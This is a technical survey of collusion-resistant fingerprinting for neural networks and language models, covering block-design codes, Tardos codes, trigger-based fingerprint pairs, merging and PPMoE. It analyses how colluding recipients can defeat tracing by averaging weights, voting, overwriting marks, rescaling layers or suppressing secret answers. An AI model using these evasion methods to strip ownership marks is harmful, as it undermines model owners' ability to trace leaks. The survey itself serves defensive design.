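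Suppose the owner can tell, at each position in the code, whether all the colluders have a 1. This gives the owner the logical AND of their codes, a string with a 0 wherever at least one colluder has a 0. The owner then names every recipient whose code has 0s only where this string does.

This can't implicate an innocent recipient if there are at most k − 1 colluders. Two blocks share at most one place, because no pair of places appears in more than one block. Each colluder therefore shares at most one of an innocent recipient's k zeros, so with k − 1 colluders at least one of those places stays at 1.

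With k = 3, the guarantee covers two colluders but fails at three. If recipients 2, 4 and 7 collude, the AND of their codes is 0000001. That string also has a zero everywhere recipient 1's code does, and any three of recipients 1, 2, 4 and 7 would have produced it. The owner knows that at least three of the four are guilty but can't tell which one might be innocent.

### From codes to weights and back

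To put a code into a copy, Chen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Turn each 1 in the code into +1 and each 0 into −1. Call these values b₁ to b_v.
2. Take v secret patterns u₁ to u_v, each a list of v numbers with length one and all at right angles to one another, and add them up with those signs: f = b₁u₁ + … + b_v u_v.
3. Average the weights of one layer over its filters, which gives a list w, and multiply it by a secret random matrix X, as in the method of Uchida and colleagues.
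4. Fine-tune the network to lower L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f − Xw), where L₀ is the ordinary cost, MSE is the mean squared difference, and γ = 0.1.

To read the code, the owner computes Xw from the suspect model and correlates it with each of the v patterns. A correlation above 0.85 counts as a 1, and anything else as a 0.

Because the patterns are at right angles to each other and have length one, the extra term is the same as requiring v weighted sums of the weights to equal +1 or −1. Uchida and colleagues also read each bit from a weighted sum, but they train only for the right sign, so the sums can be any size. *DeepMarks* fixes the size, which lets the owner distinguish positions where all the colluders' codes agree from positions where they differ.

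If recipients 6 and 7 average their copies, the correlations become the averages of their signs: 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0. Only the first two are above 0.85, so the owner reads 1100000. Wherever recipient 6 or 7 has a zero, that string also has a zero. Each of the other five recipients has a zero in the first or second place, where the string has a 1, so none of them took part.

The threshold has to be this high because one colluder with a different bit lowers the correlation less as the coalition grows. If one of c colluders has a 0 and the rest have a 1, the correlation is 1 − 2/c, which is 0.6 for five colluders and stays below 0.85 for up to 13.

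### Results with 31 recipients

Chen and colleagues tested a codebook with v = 31 and k = 6 on two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour pictures (CIFAR-10). After marking, the digit classifier's accuracy rose from 99.52% to 99.72%, and the picture classifier's rose from 91.85% to 92.03%. Fine-tuning without a mark gave almost the same gains.

For each coalition size, Chen and colleagues tested 10,000 random coalitions in the 2018 version and 1,000 in the 2019 version. They found every colluder and accused no one else in coalitions of up to five, the theoretical limit of k − 1. With six or more, the share of colluders they found fell and eventually settled at 19.35%.

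That figure is exactly 6/31. In a large coalition, at least one member has a 0 in almost any given place, so the string becomes all zeros and fits everyone. Six recipients whose codes all have a 0 in the same place are enough to produce that string. If the tracer looks for the smallest coalition that fits, it will name six people, and a colluder will be no more likely to be among them than an innocent recipient.

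The perfect scores for coalitions of up to five are less informative than the number of trials suggests. Only 465 pairs are possible among 31 recipients, so 10,000 random pairs repeat each one about 21 times. Averaging the weights averages the correlations exactly, because each correlation is a weighted sum. Tracing small coalitions therefore has to work once the owner can read each copy accurately enough. This also explains why Chen and colleagues got nearly identical results on both networks.

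The experiments can test whether the marks survive further changes to the averaged model. Pruning 10%, 50% or 99% of the weights left the limit at five colluders on both networks. In the 2018 version, fine-tuning with the original training loss, without the fingerprint term, also left the limit at five. In the 2019 version, Chen and colleagues instead imitated fine-tuning by adding random noise to the weights of single copies, and found that the network's accuracy fell before the code was damaged. This is weaker evidence, because real fine-tuning changes weights in a coordinated way that helps the network keep working.

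Overwriting did more damage. Each colluder used their own secret matrices to write a new fingerprint into their copy, and the coalition then averaged the copies. Tracing worked as before when the new fingerprints were in a different layer from the owner's, but when they were in the same layer, small coalitions, which the owner could otherwise trace perfectly, often escaped. Colluders don't know which layer the owner used, but they could write fingerprints into several. Chen and colleagues reply that this might make the network less accurate, but they did not test it.

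As the coalition grows, fewer misread bits are needed to implicate an innocent recipient. With two colluders, at least four of the innocent recipient's six places are still 1, so it takes at least four errors to implicate that recipient, but with five colluders one error can be enough.

Some details of the tests are hard to reconcile. The 2018 version places the mark in the first convolutional layer. In the digit recogniser, that layer has 3 × 3 filters and one input channel, so averaging over the filters leaves nine numbers, which can't carry 31 independent bits. The same version reports that the code in the picture classifier survived the removal of 99.99% of the weights. The first layer of such a network typically has well under 10,000 weights, so none would be left. Chen and colleagues may have marked a later layer or counted the pruning differently, but anyone repeating the experiment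 would need to know.

### Are block designs better than simpler marks?

Chen and colleagues compared their codes with two alternatives, and neither comparison settles the question.

An alternative to *DeepMarks* was to give each recipient separate bits with the method of Uchida and colleagues. In a test on the picture classifier with 31 recipients, the first three averaged their marked layers, and recipient 1 put the result into their copy. The combined models were as accurate as before, at 92.18% with the Uchida marks and 92.14% with *DeepMarks*. Chen and colleagues identified the colluders 100% of the time with *DeepMarks* and 3.84% with the Uchida marks.

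However, Uchida and colleagues never proposed a way to trace colluders, so Chen and colleagues devised one. They listed all the coalitions that could have produced the string they read and picked one at random. Looking for the codes closest to that string would have worked better. If each recipient had a random code of 256 bits, the length that Uchida and colleagues used, each of three colluders would match the combined string in about 192 places and an innocent recipient in about 128, give or take eight. Accusing everyone with at least 160 matches would identify exactly the right three more than 99% of the time. The 3.84% is therefore due more to the tracer than to the marks.

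The other option was to give each recipient a single pattern at right angles to all the others. With 30 recipients, Chen and colleagues could identify three colluders, but when seven colluded, they could not set a threshold that caught all seven without falsely accusing recipient 30. They conclude that such patterns fade too quickly when recipients collude.

But they embedded these patterns much more weakly than *DeepMarks* embeds its fingerprints. A *DeepMarks* fingerprint is the sum of 31 patterns, which makes it √31, or about 5.6, times as long as a single pattern. Averaging seven copies cut each colluder's trace to about 0.14, whereas patterns the length of a *DeepMarks* fingerprint would have left about 0.8.

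Later results also suggest that simple patterns can work well. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used them in their 2024 study of federated learning, in which many organisations (data-owners) train a model together without sharing their data. They could fit up to 1,000 patterns in a layer of 73,728 weights, and gave one to each of 100 data-owners. To trace a leak, they divide each data-owner's correlation by the length of the mark. With c equal contributors, each colluder should then score 1/√c, or about 0.41 for six colluders, and everyone else about zero. They tried 500 random coalitions of each size and found that a threshold of 0.11 would have caught all the colluders with no false accusations, even when six colluders had also pruned 80% of the model. They chose the threshold after seeing the scores, but the gap between colluders' and other data-owners' scores was wide enough that this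 probably made little difference.

### How many recipients fit into a codebook?

A design with blocks of k places out of v serves

n = v(v − 1) / (k(k − 1))

recipients, because each block uses up k(k − 1)/2 of the v(v − 1)/2 available pairs. Dividing by the code length gives the number of recipients per bit, which Chen and colleagues call β:

β = n/v = (v − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

Their codebooks for 13 and 31 recipients both have β = 1, so they serve no more recipients than the same number of separate patterns would. The 2019 version also reports results for a codebook with v = 133 and k = 11, but the formula gives 159.6 recipients for those values, so no such design can exist. The intended value may have been k = 12, which gives 133 recipients and again β = 1.

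The advantage appears only when the codes are long compared with the blocks. For a fixed k, the required length grows roughly with the square root of the number of recipients. The 2018 version states this saving without the condition, but *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia* limits it to "a given number of colluders". The table compares the three codebooks in the tests (assuming k = 12 for the largest) with three longer ones that nobody has tried in a network.

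| Code length v | Block size k | Colluders the owner can trace | Recipients n | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| 31 | 6 | 5 | 31 | 1 |
| 133 | 12 | 11 | 133 | 1 |
| 247 | 3 | 2 | 10,127 | 41 |
| about 550 | 6 | 5 | about 10,000 | 18 |
| 781 | 6 | 5 | 20,306 | 26 |

The formula doesn't guarantee that a design exists for every v and k. Designs with k = 3 exist whenever v leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by six, so the 247-bit codebook does exist. The 781-bit codebook comes from a standard geometric construction, which the 2018 version mentions.

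For 10,000 recipients and five colluders, a block design needs about 550 bits, which is less than the theoretical minimum of about 810 for large coalitions. That minimum applies when colluders may choose either value wherever their codes differ. Block designs need fewer bits because they assume that colluders average their copies and that the owner can see where those copies' codes differ.

Long codes also need a large layer. The method sets the exact value of every weighted sum, so a layer needs at least as many averaged weights as the code has bits. The layer that Uchida and colleagues marked has 576 such weights. A 550-bit code would leave the network very little freedom in those weights, and a 781-bit code wouldn't fit.

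### Ways around the threshold

In the *DeepMarks* tests, all colluders contributed equally, but the effect of unequal contributions can be calculated. If a recipient supplies a share α of the average and is the only colluder with a 0 at some position in the code, the correlation there is 1 − 2α. When α is below 7.5%, the correlation stays above 0.85, so the owner reads a 1 and misses that recipient.

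With two colluders, the owner would still identify the main contributor, but three can cause more confusion. If the shares are 86%, 7% and 7%, the two minor contributors usually affect the string only in the one position where both have a 0. The string then has seven zeros, but a single code has six and the AND of two codes has 11, so no coalition matches exactly. The owner could still find the main contributor by looking for recipients whose zeros all appear in the string.

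Raising the threshold to 0.98 would reveal contributions down to 1%. But it would also turn a 1 into a 0 whenever a correlation dropped by just over 0.02, which ordinary fine-tuning might cause.

A recipient could also exploit the fixed threshold without colluding. The digit recogniser uses ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. With these units, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 0.8 and the next layer's weights by 1.25 leaves the outputs unchanged. If the first of these layers carries the mark, every +1 becomes +0.8 and the owner reads only zeros. The owner can easily correct for this by measuring the correlations relative to the overall length of the mark, as Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González do with their patterns, but *DeepMarks* does not do this.

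### Tardos codes in secret answers

Block designs are harder to use for black-box checking, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their answers. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) therefore uses Tardos codes, which work whatever the colluders do, as long as they can't produce a symbol that none of them has.

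In this scheme, all recipients share the same 1,000 trigger images, but each recipient's copy is trained to give its own set of labels for them. With ten classes, each symbol of the code is one of ten labels instead of a bit. The owner draws the labels at random with secret probabilities that vary from trigger to trigger. Each label the suspect model outputs raises or lowers every recipient's score, with rarer labels counting for more, as in Tardos's binary codes. The owner tests the triggers one at a time and stops once someone's score is high enough to accuse them.

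Sharing the triggers saves many queries because each answer is evidence for or against every recipient. If each recipient had separate triggers with random labels, the chance of getting six correct answers by luck would be one in a million, but testing all 100 recipients would take about 600 queries. With shared triggers, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González needed 18 queries on average to identify a single leaker.

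They trained 100 copies of a small digit recogniser and averaged the copies in random coalitions of up to six. They identified at least one colluder in every coalition, including 2,500 further coalitions of six. Marking the model with both these triggers and patterns in the weights lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 97.64% to 97.46%.

Colluders did sometimes produce a label that none of them had. The table shows how often this happened, as a share of the triggers.

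| Copies combined | No further attack | After fine-tuning | After pruning 80% of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 15.1% | 31.7% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 15.6% | 29.0% |

Tracing still worked because the owner could make up for the useless answers with more queries, but only if all copies started from the same initial weights. The triggers worked best when they were random noise, which a host could easily recognise and block. When the triggers were ordinary pictures of digits, the averaged model tended to revert to the correct label.

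### Why it failed in joint training, and what fixed it

In federated learning, a central server repeatedly collects the data owners' updates and sends back new copies of the model. The server can put a different mark in each copy, but updates from one marked copy also affect the others.

In their 2024 study, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González divided 52,500 images of digits equally among 100 data-owners. In each of 1,640 rounds, ten data-owners contributed an update, and the server trained each copy of the model a little further on 1,000 shared triggers, using labels specific to that copy. The researchers aimed to keep the chance of a false accusation to at most one in a million.

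With no other precautions, every copy learnt its labels almost perfectly, but tracing almost always failed when recipients colluded. The server missed both colluders in 497 of 500 pairs, and all six in all 500 larger coalitions. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González found that very few neurons responded to the triggers, which probably explains why averaging the copies removed the labels.

Their remedy was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network (here 20%) during training so that it can't rely on a few neurons. With dropout, they missed no coalition. When six colluders averaged their copies and pruned 80% of the result, accusing one of them took 97 queries on average. This rose to 140 if the server marked the copies less often in the later rounds to save computation.

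Even without dropout, the server could trace any single leaker who left the copy unchanged. But it missed 84% of single leakers who fine-tuned their copies and 72% of those who pruned them, so a good score on an unaltered copy is very weak evidence that the marks will survive an attack.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2025), in *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, reduced the number of queries further. Before embedding the labels, they shrank the weights that seemed least important to the main task, so that the marks would rely on weights an attacker is less likely to change. This generally helped with up to ten colluders, though one of their two ways of choosing the weights did less well after fine-tuning. They used the same small digit recogniser and said it was an open question whether the method is practical in harder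 settings.

### Larger networks

In *BlackCATT* (2026), Rodríguez-Lois, Pérez-González and three colleagues report that neither dropout nor shrinking the weights helped much in larger networks. When two copies were averaged, the resulting model's responses to the triggers had little to do with what either copy had learnt.

Their new method prepares each copy for collusion during training. While teaching copy j its labels, the server averages it with each of five other copies in turn. It then penalises the averaged model unless it gives the labels of either copy. For each partner m, the penalty is

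min(CE(labels of j), CE(labels of m)),

where CE (cross-entropy) is small when the averaged model gives those labels. The server also gradually alters the trigger images to make the different labels easier to learn.

The tests used two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, with 250 triggers and usually 20 data-owners. At the end of training, the server traced all 100 random pairs of colluders on both networks. With five colluders, it missed none on ResNet18, which sorted pictures into 100 classes, but missed 54% on VGG16, which had ten. This may be partly because a label chosen from 100 carries twice as much information as one chosen from ten, though the networks also differ in other ways.

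Colluders who fine-tuned and pruned the averaged model were harder to catch. The server would still probably catch coalitions of up to three with ten classes and up to four with 100. The method also worked fairly well when colluders took whole layers at random from their copies, although the server had trained only against averaging.

Leaving early was a more effective way to escape. On VGG16, two data-owners who kept their copies from round 250 had a model with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 87.6% at the end of training. The server missed 63% of such pairs even when it used the trigger images from that round, and missed all of them when it used the final trigger images. This can't happen if the owner finishes training before handing out any copies.

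The experiments produced no false accusations with the limit set at its usual one in a million, but they were far too small to confirm that rate. So *BlackCATT* also reports tests with the limit relaxed to 10%. The highest rate of accusing the wrong data-owner was 4.2%, with five colluders among 40 data-owners. When the server tested 250 unmarked models, it wrongly accused someone in 8.4% of cases. Both rates are within the limit, although the theory assumes that the triggers don't depend on the labels, and here the server adjusts the triggers to fit the labels.

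Many of the earlier studies' results relied on a setting that spreads the labels more evenly over the classes, because it seemed to suit the way averaged networks behave. *BlackCATT* casts some doubt on those results, since the same setting sometimes led to false accusations of particular data-owners there. This happened mainly on VGG16 after colluders had pruned the model heavily and retrained it. The network then reverted to its ordinary tendencies, and data-owners whose assigned labels happened to match them looked guilty.

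## How many fingerprints must a language model hold to expose colluders?

The number of fingerprints needed depends mostly on how many recipients collude. In a test by Nasery and colleagues, about 500 fingerprint pairs per copy were enough to identify at least one of three colluders among 2,048 recipients almost every time. Their proof guarantees this result only with about 5,600 pairs per copy. For four colluders, the guarantee requires about 106,000 pairs, but the most they have put into one model is 24,576.

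Collusion is one reason why scalability is defined by the number of fingerprint pairs a model can hold. Even without collusion, an owner needs many pairs to replace exposed ones and avoid errors. Coalitions raise the number much further because copies then have to share pairs.

### How many pairs fit into one model?

Nasery and colleagues trained 24,576 prompt-answer pairs, about a hundred times as many as in earlier schemes, into Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of quality. At ten pairs per check, that is enough for about 2,450 checks. When they instead paired ordinary English prompts with random answers, the model got worse after only 256 pairs.

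Much of the improvement comes from Perinucleus sampling, which picks unusual but sensible answers. Two safeguards during training also help. One adds a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their original values. The other mixes ordinary text with the secret pairs, so that the model behaves as before on everything else.

The gains from the safeguards and from Perinucleus answers overlap, probably because both limit how far the weights have to move. With 1,024 pairs, the safeguards added 12.3 points to the average test score with random answers, but only 3.1 points with Perinucleus answers. The safeguards may matter more with 24,576 pairs.

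The pairs also have to survive any fine-tuning the recipients do. After Nasery and colleagues inserted 8,192 pairs and fine-tuned the model on standard post-training data, more than 60% still worked. That is at least 4,900 pairs, but the owner doesn't know which ones. If the owner tries ten prompts, about six will match, and an unmarked model could match six or more by luck up to 7.7% of the time (assuming the worst-case chance of one in three per prompt). Trying 200 prompts would make both false and missed identifications rare, but would use up the pairs 20 times as fast.

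### Why do copies have to share pairs?

If each recipient's copy has its own fingerprint pairs, three recipients can hide all of them by taking a majority vote on every answer, whether each copy holds ten pairs or 24,576. A pair can expose this coalition only if at least two of the three copies contain it.

The owner can't know in advance who will collude, so Nasery and colleagues share the pairs out at random:

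1. Create M pairs in total.
2. For each copy, go through all M pairs and include each one with probability p.
3. When a suspect model appears, try all M prompts and note which secret answers come back.
4. Give each recipient one point for every one of those answers that their copy was trained to give.
5. Name the recipient with the highest score.

If a single recipient leaks an unaltered copy, that recipient should score about Mp. Anyone else's copy has each of those pairs with probability p, so everyone else should score about Mp². (The paper prints N, its symbol for the number of copies, instead of M in both formulas, which must be a slip.)

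Colluders who run their copies side by side can return the majority's answer, return the minority's, or refuse to answer when the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues assume only that if all the copies give the same answer, the colluders return it. This unanimity assumption is the marking assumption applied to answers instead of bits.

The table gives the expected numbers for three colluders with the test's settings, p = 0.243 and M = 2,048, assuming that copies without a given pair all give the same ordinary answer.

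| What the suspect model returns | Secret answers the owner sees | Score of each colluder | Score of an innocent recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy's answers, no collusion | 498 | 498 (the leaker) | 121 |
| The majority's answer | 304 | 212 | 74 |
| The minority's answer | 885 | 315 | 215 |
| A refusal unless all three agree | 29 | 29 | 7 |

The minority strategy brings innocent recipients' scores closest to the colluders', but the highest score among the 2,045 innocent recipients would still typically be about 260, well below 315. Refusing leaves the owner with only 29 secret answers, but each colluder's copy has all 29. The chance that an innocent recipient's copy has all of any nine given pairs is about three in a million, so nine answers would usually be enough.

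These numbers agree with the test, in which detection was nearly perfect with more than 2,048 pairs in total. With a quarter as many, the refusing coalition would give only about seven secret answers, and an innocent recipient would sometimes match them all.

The value of p must be neither too large nor too small. When K colluders return a secret answer that only one of them knows, that colluder gains a point, so colluders gain 1/K on average, while innocent recipients gain p on average. If p were above 1/K, colluders could use the minority strategy to raise innocent recipients' scores faster than their own. If p is very small, hardly any pairs will be shared by all the colluders, and those are the only pairs they have to reveal.

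The scheme can guarantee catching only one colluder, because three recipients could agree to always return the first one's answer. This strategy satisfies the unanimity assumption and leaves no evidence of the other two.

Another limitation is that someone always has the highest score, and that person may be innocent if the coalition is larger than the owner planned for. A Tardos code makes a false accusation much less likely, because the owner accuses only people whose scores exceed a threshold.

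### How many pairs does the guarantee need?

The proof covers every strategy that satisfies the unanimity assumption, and it needs many more pairs than the test did. It sets p = 1/(2K) and requires that

M · pᴷ ≥ 4K ln(2N/δ),

where N is the number of copies and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The left-hand side is the expected number of pairs that all K colluders share. Multiplying M by p gives the number of pairs in each copy, which has to be at least

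2(2K)ᴷ ln(2N/δ).

For 2,048 copies and a 1% chance of failure, the logarithm is about 12.9. The last column of the table shows what a Tardos code would need, calculated with the constant of 23.79 that Laarhoven and de Weger proved.

| Colluders K | p | Pairs in total | Pairs per copy | Pairs per copy with a Tardos code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1,650 | 410 | 580 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 33,500 | 5,600 | 1,300 |
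| 4 | 1/8 | 847,000 | 106,000 | 2,300 |
| 5 | 1/10 | 25.8 million | 2.6 million | 3,600 |

Llama-3.1-8B can easily hold enough fingerprints to guarantee protection against three colluders, but protection against four requires more than four times the largest number that Nasery and colleagues inserted. With five colluders and p = 1/10, all five share only one fingerprint in 100,000. The number of recipients matters far less because it appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 2,048 to 10,000 copies raises the required number of fingerprints by about 12%.

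For three colluders, the proof requires about 16 times as many pairs in total as the test used. Part of the gap comes from p, because three colluders share about three times as many pairs when p is 0.243 as when it is 1/6. The rest arises because the proof covers all strategies and uses approximations, so 5,600 may be much more than an owner needs.

The steep growth comes from giving every pair the same p, and isn't inherent in fingerprint pairs. In a Tardos code, having a pair counts as a 1 and not having it counts as a 0, and the probability varies from pair to pair. Some pairs go to nearly every copy, so even a large coalition will share many of those. On average, a copy has half the pairs. By this calculation, 3,600 pairs per copy would be enough for five colluders, which is well below the number the model has held. The figure assumes that the owner reads every answer correctly, so more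 pairs would be needed to allow for forgetting.

Besides requiring more capacity, a larger M may reduce the number of times the owner can trace a coalition. Each trace requires trying all M prompts, and the owner may not be able to reuse any of them. In that case, a model that holds 24,576 pairs could support 49 traces at 500 pairs each, but only four at 5,600.

At the speed reported in *OML*, four GPUs would take about six weeks to insert 500 pairs into each of 2,048 copies, and about 15 months to insert 5,600 into each.

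### Are large coalitions too expensive?

The guarantee becomes impractical at four colluders, which might not matter much if large coalitions are unlikely. Nasery and colleagues argue that they are, because K colluders have to run K copies of the model, which makes every answer K times as expensive. This is true of colluders who vote on each answer, but those who average their weights get a single model that costs no more to run than one copy.

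In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared averaging models' weights with combining their outputs, using 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The best single version classified 80.38% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly, and the average of all 72 classified 79.97% correctly. Averaging only versions that improved the result raised accuracy to 81.03%. Running all 72 and combining their outputs gave 81.19%, but took 72 times the computation of one model. Fingerprinted copies of a language model should average at least as well, since they differ only in their secret pairs.

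Whether a secret answer survives averaging probably depends on how many of the colluders' copies have it. When Nasery and colleagues merged a fingerprinted model with another model in equal parts, 61% to 74% of the pairs survived. When the fingerprinted model contributed only 20%, about 4% to 12% did. A pair that only one of five colluders has would be in a similar position, so averaging the five copies would remove most such pairs but probably keep those that all five share. For the owner, this is close to the difficult case in which the coalition reveals only what it must, and running the averaged model costs the colluders no more than running one copy.

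Shared pairs may not always survive averaging. Two copies may have learnt the same answer by changing different weights, in which case averaging would weaken both changes. In *BlackCATT*, averaging defeated ordinary training in image classifiers, although each copy had different answers to the same triggers. An owner could test this for a given model by averaging a few copies and counting how many shared answers remain.

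Colluders still have to get several copies, which may mean paying for several licences, and each additional person could expose the others. These seem better reasons to expect small coalitions than the cost of running the model.

### How well do secret answers survive merging?

People often merge open language models to combine their skills, so researchers have tested whether secret answers survive merging. Most of the tested schemes are meant to prove ownership, and the tests merge a marked model with an unmarked one. The results are therefore better evidence about pairs that only some colluders have than about pairs that all of them share.

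How well fingerprints survive merging and fine-tuning varies a lot between schemes. In *DNF* (2026), the natural-language pairs of Chain & Hash had mostly disappeared once the marked model's share of the merge fell to 50% or 60%, depending on the merging method, and none survived fine-tuning. Pairs with rare tokens in their prompts, as in *Instructional Fingerprinting*, lasted much longer under merging, and all survived fine-tuning. *ForgetMark* (2026) reports the same order under merging, and Chain & Hash was also the most fragile under merging in *CTCC* (2025).

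An owner who needs black-box checking faces a trade-off, because prompts that look like ordinary questions are harder for a host to recognise but were also easier to erase in these comparisons. However, more than 60% of the Perinucleus pairs survived fine-tuning, so natural prompts may not fully explain the losses. *ForgetMark* instead trains the model to avoid certain answers it would normally give. Its marks withstood merging well but faded as fine-tuning continued.

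*MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result for rare tokens. In its tests on models based on LLaMA-2, the pairs from *Instructional Fingerprinting* nearly disappeared when the marked model made up half of the merged one. *DNF* compared the schemes on Mistral models, so the difference may come from the model or from what the researchers merged it with. A survival rate measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

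*MergePrint* also proposes a remedy, which is to prepare the pairs for merging during training. Yamabe and colleagues start with a base model that has weights θ_b and an owner's model with weights θ_o. They imitate a merged model by keeping only a fraction α of the owner's changes:

θ_merged = θ_b + α(θ_o − θ_b).

They then train the owner's weights until this diluted model gives the secret answer, with α = 0.1. Before that, they search for a prompt that already makes the answer fairly likely, so the weights don't have to change much. The whole process takes less than ten minutes.

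A model merged from three others, two of which had different fingerprint pairs, gave both secret answers at least 99% of the time on average. Most pairs also survived merges of up to seven models.

If an owner could do this for many pairs, recipients wouldn't have to share any. Each colluder's own pairs would still work in the averaged model, so the owner might identify the whole coalition instead of one member. But the search produces odd-looking prompts that a host could easily filter out, and nobody has shown that one model can hold hundreds of such pairs. The method also wouldn't help against colluders who vote on each answer, since every secret answer would again be in the minority.

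### What if the host suppresses the answers?

The tracing guarantee depends on the coalition returning any answer that all its copies agree on, but a hostile host can return something else. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* tested ten black-box schemes against hosts that know how a scheme works but not the secret pairs. These hosts completely defeated eight of the schemes, including Perinucleus pairs and *MergePrint*, while keeping most of the model's usefulness. Their attacks succeeded against the other two 94% and 65% of the time.

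These attacks are more worrying than ordinary forgetting. If fine-tuning erases 40% of the pairs at random, the owner can compensate by adding more. Adding pairs does little against a host that suppresses secret answers as a class, because it can defeat 24,576 of them about as easily as ten. The owner can accept looser matches, such as a key word anywhere in the reply, but stronger versions of the attacks still worked against this.

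*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of three language models that answer together. The groups suppressed most or all of the secret answers from three existing schemes, and generally did ordinary tasks at least as well as the main model alone. Each secret answer belonged to one model, so the results confirm that pairs held by only one model fail against voting. The tests did not cover pairs that all three models share.

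Colluders don't know the secret prompts, so they can't check whether they have removed the marks. *BlackCATT* argues that this uncertainty preserves some of the deterrent effect even when an attack is strong.

Nasery and colleagues do not test the fairly ordinary case in which recipients both collude and fine-tune. Assuming that 60% of pairs survive fine-tuning gives a rough estimate of how many the owner would need. If three colluders average their copies and then fine-tune the result once, the owner would need about 1.7 times as many pairs, or 9,300 per copy, for the guarantee. If each colluder fine-tunes separately and they answer only when all three agree, a shared pair has to survive in all three copies. If survival is independent across copies, only 22% of shared pairs would, and the owner would need about 26,000 pairs per copy, slightly more than the model has held. This second figure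 is probably too high, since the same pairs are likely to be fragile in every copy.

### Would access to the weights help?

An owner who can inspect the suspect model's weights doesn't have to rely on what the host returns. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes PPMoE, a scheme that uses this access to check mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small networks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

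In PPMoE, each recipient's code has k positions, and each position holds one of q symbols. The owner trains one adapter, a small set of changes to the weights, for every combination of position and symbol. To make a recipient's copy, the owner adds the k adapters that match the code, without further training. A secret trigger for each position steers the router to an expert that represents the symbol at that position.

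The owner can also read the code without the triggers by subtracting the original weights from the suspect model's and using least squares to estimate how much of each adapter the difference contains. In a single copy, the estimates are close to 1 for the recipient's own adapters and close to 0 for the rest. In an average of several copies, each estimate gives the share of colluders who have the corresponding symbol. This is far more informative than a trigger response, which shows only whether the model returns the secret answer.

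The next table shows the size of the largest coalition in which Liu and colleagues found every colluder in every trial. The number in brackets is the size of the largest coalition in which they always found at least one. They tested coalitions of up to 100.

| Code | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 places, 4 symbols | 5 (8) | 2 (3) | 0 (0) |
| 16 places, 4 symbols | 20 (30) | 8 (8) | 5 (5) |
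| 32 places, 4 symbols | 64 (100) | 16 (20) | 8 (8) |
| 12 places, 16 symbols | 64 (100) | 50 (64) | 20 (20) |

The shortest code fails with 10,000 recipients because it can't distinguish enough pairs of them. Two colluders can produce ten combinations of symbols in each place, or 100 million over eight places. There are about 50 million pairs, but some combinations are much more common than others, so many pairs produce the same result. When the evidence fits more than one coalition, the owner accuses nobody.

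A code with twelve positions, each holding one of 16 symbols, has only 48 bits, yet it was enough to find 20 colluders among 10,000 recipients. As with block designs, such a short code is enough only because the colluders average their weights. All five language models gave identical results, which suggests the test measured the codes more than the networks.

PPMoE's codes can also be read from the model's text output. Liu and colleagues recovered 234 of 240 complete codes this way, using 128 queries per copy. But they tested only single copies, and a host might notice the triggers, which are rare strings. The collusion tests all used the weights, so they don't show whether an owner could identify colluders when the model is running behind someone else's service.

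## Can an owner make combined copies useless instead of tracing them?

An owner can make combined copies useless if the recipients do nothing more than combine their models' weights. In tests by Fei and colleagues, each fingerprinted copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 worked normally, but an average of two copies produced badly damaged images. The protection lasts only until colluders find a way to undo it, and researchers have already undone several similar defences.

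Fei and colleagues prefer prevention to tracing because marks in image generators hold too few bits for a tracing code, and because tracing can begin only after a coalition has made its model. However, the threat of being traced may stop some recipients from colluding at all, which weakens the second reason.

### How two working copies average to a broken one

Many different sets of weights give a network exactly the same outputs. Fei and colleagues use this fact on the module that carries each recipient's code (two convolution layers with a scale and a shift between them). Before handing out a copy, the owner makes three random changes to the module, different for each recipient:

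1. Reorder its 128 channels, keeping each channel's incoming weights, scale, shift and outgoing weights together.
2. Multiply each channel's incoming weights, outgoing weights, scale and shift by a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄, chosen so that a₁a₂a₃ = 1 and a₂a₄ = 1. The factors then cancel in the output.
3. Flip some of the signs, which is the same operation with factors of +1 and −1.

For example, a module might have one input x and two units. In copy A, the first unit multiplies x by 3 and the second multiplies it by 1. The module then adds 2 times the first result to 4 times the second. The owner turns copy A into copy B in three steps.

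| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | (3·2 + 1·4)x = 10x |
| Swap the units | 1, 3 | 4, 2 | (1·4 + 3·2)x = 10x |
| Double the first unit's incoming weight and halve its outgoing weight | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | (2·2 + 3·2)x = 10x |
| Flip the second unit's signs (copy B) | 2, −3 | 2, −2 | (2·2 + 3·2)x = 10x |
| Average of A and B | 2.5, −1 | 2, 1 | (2.5·2 − 1·1)x = 4x |

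Colluders could repair this toy module by multiplying its output by 2.5. In the real module, averaging mixes 128 channels in different proportions, so multiplying by a single number does not repair it.

### What happened to the images

Fei and colleagues found that averaging two transformed copies raised the FID from 24.0 to 79.5 (lower scores mean better images). Without the transformations, averaging left the FID almost unchanged.

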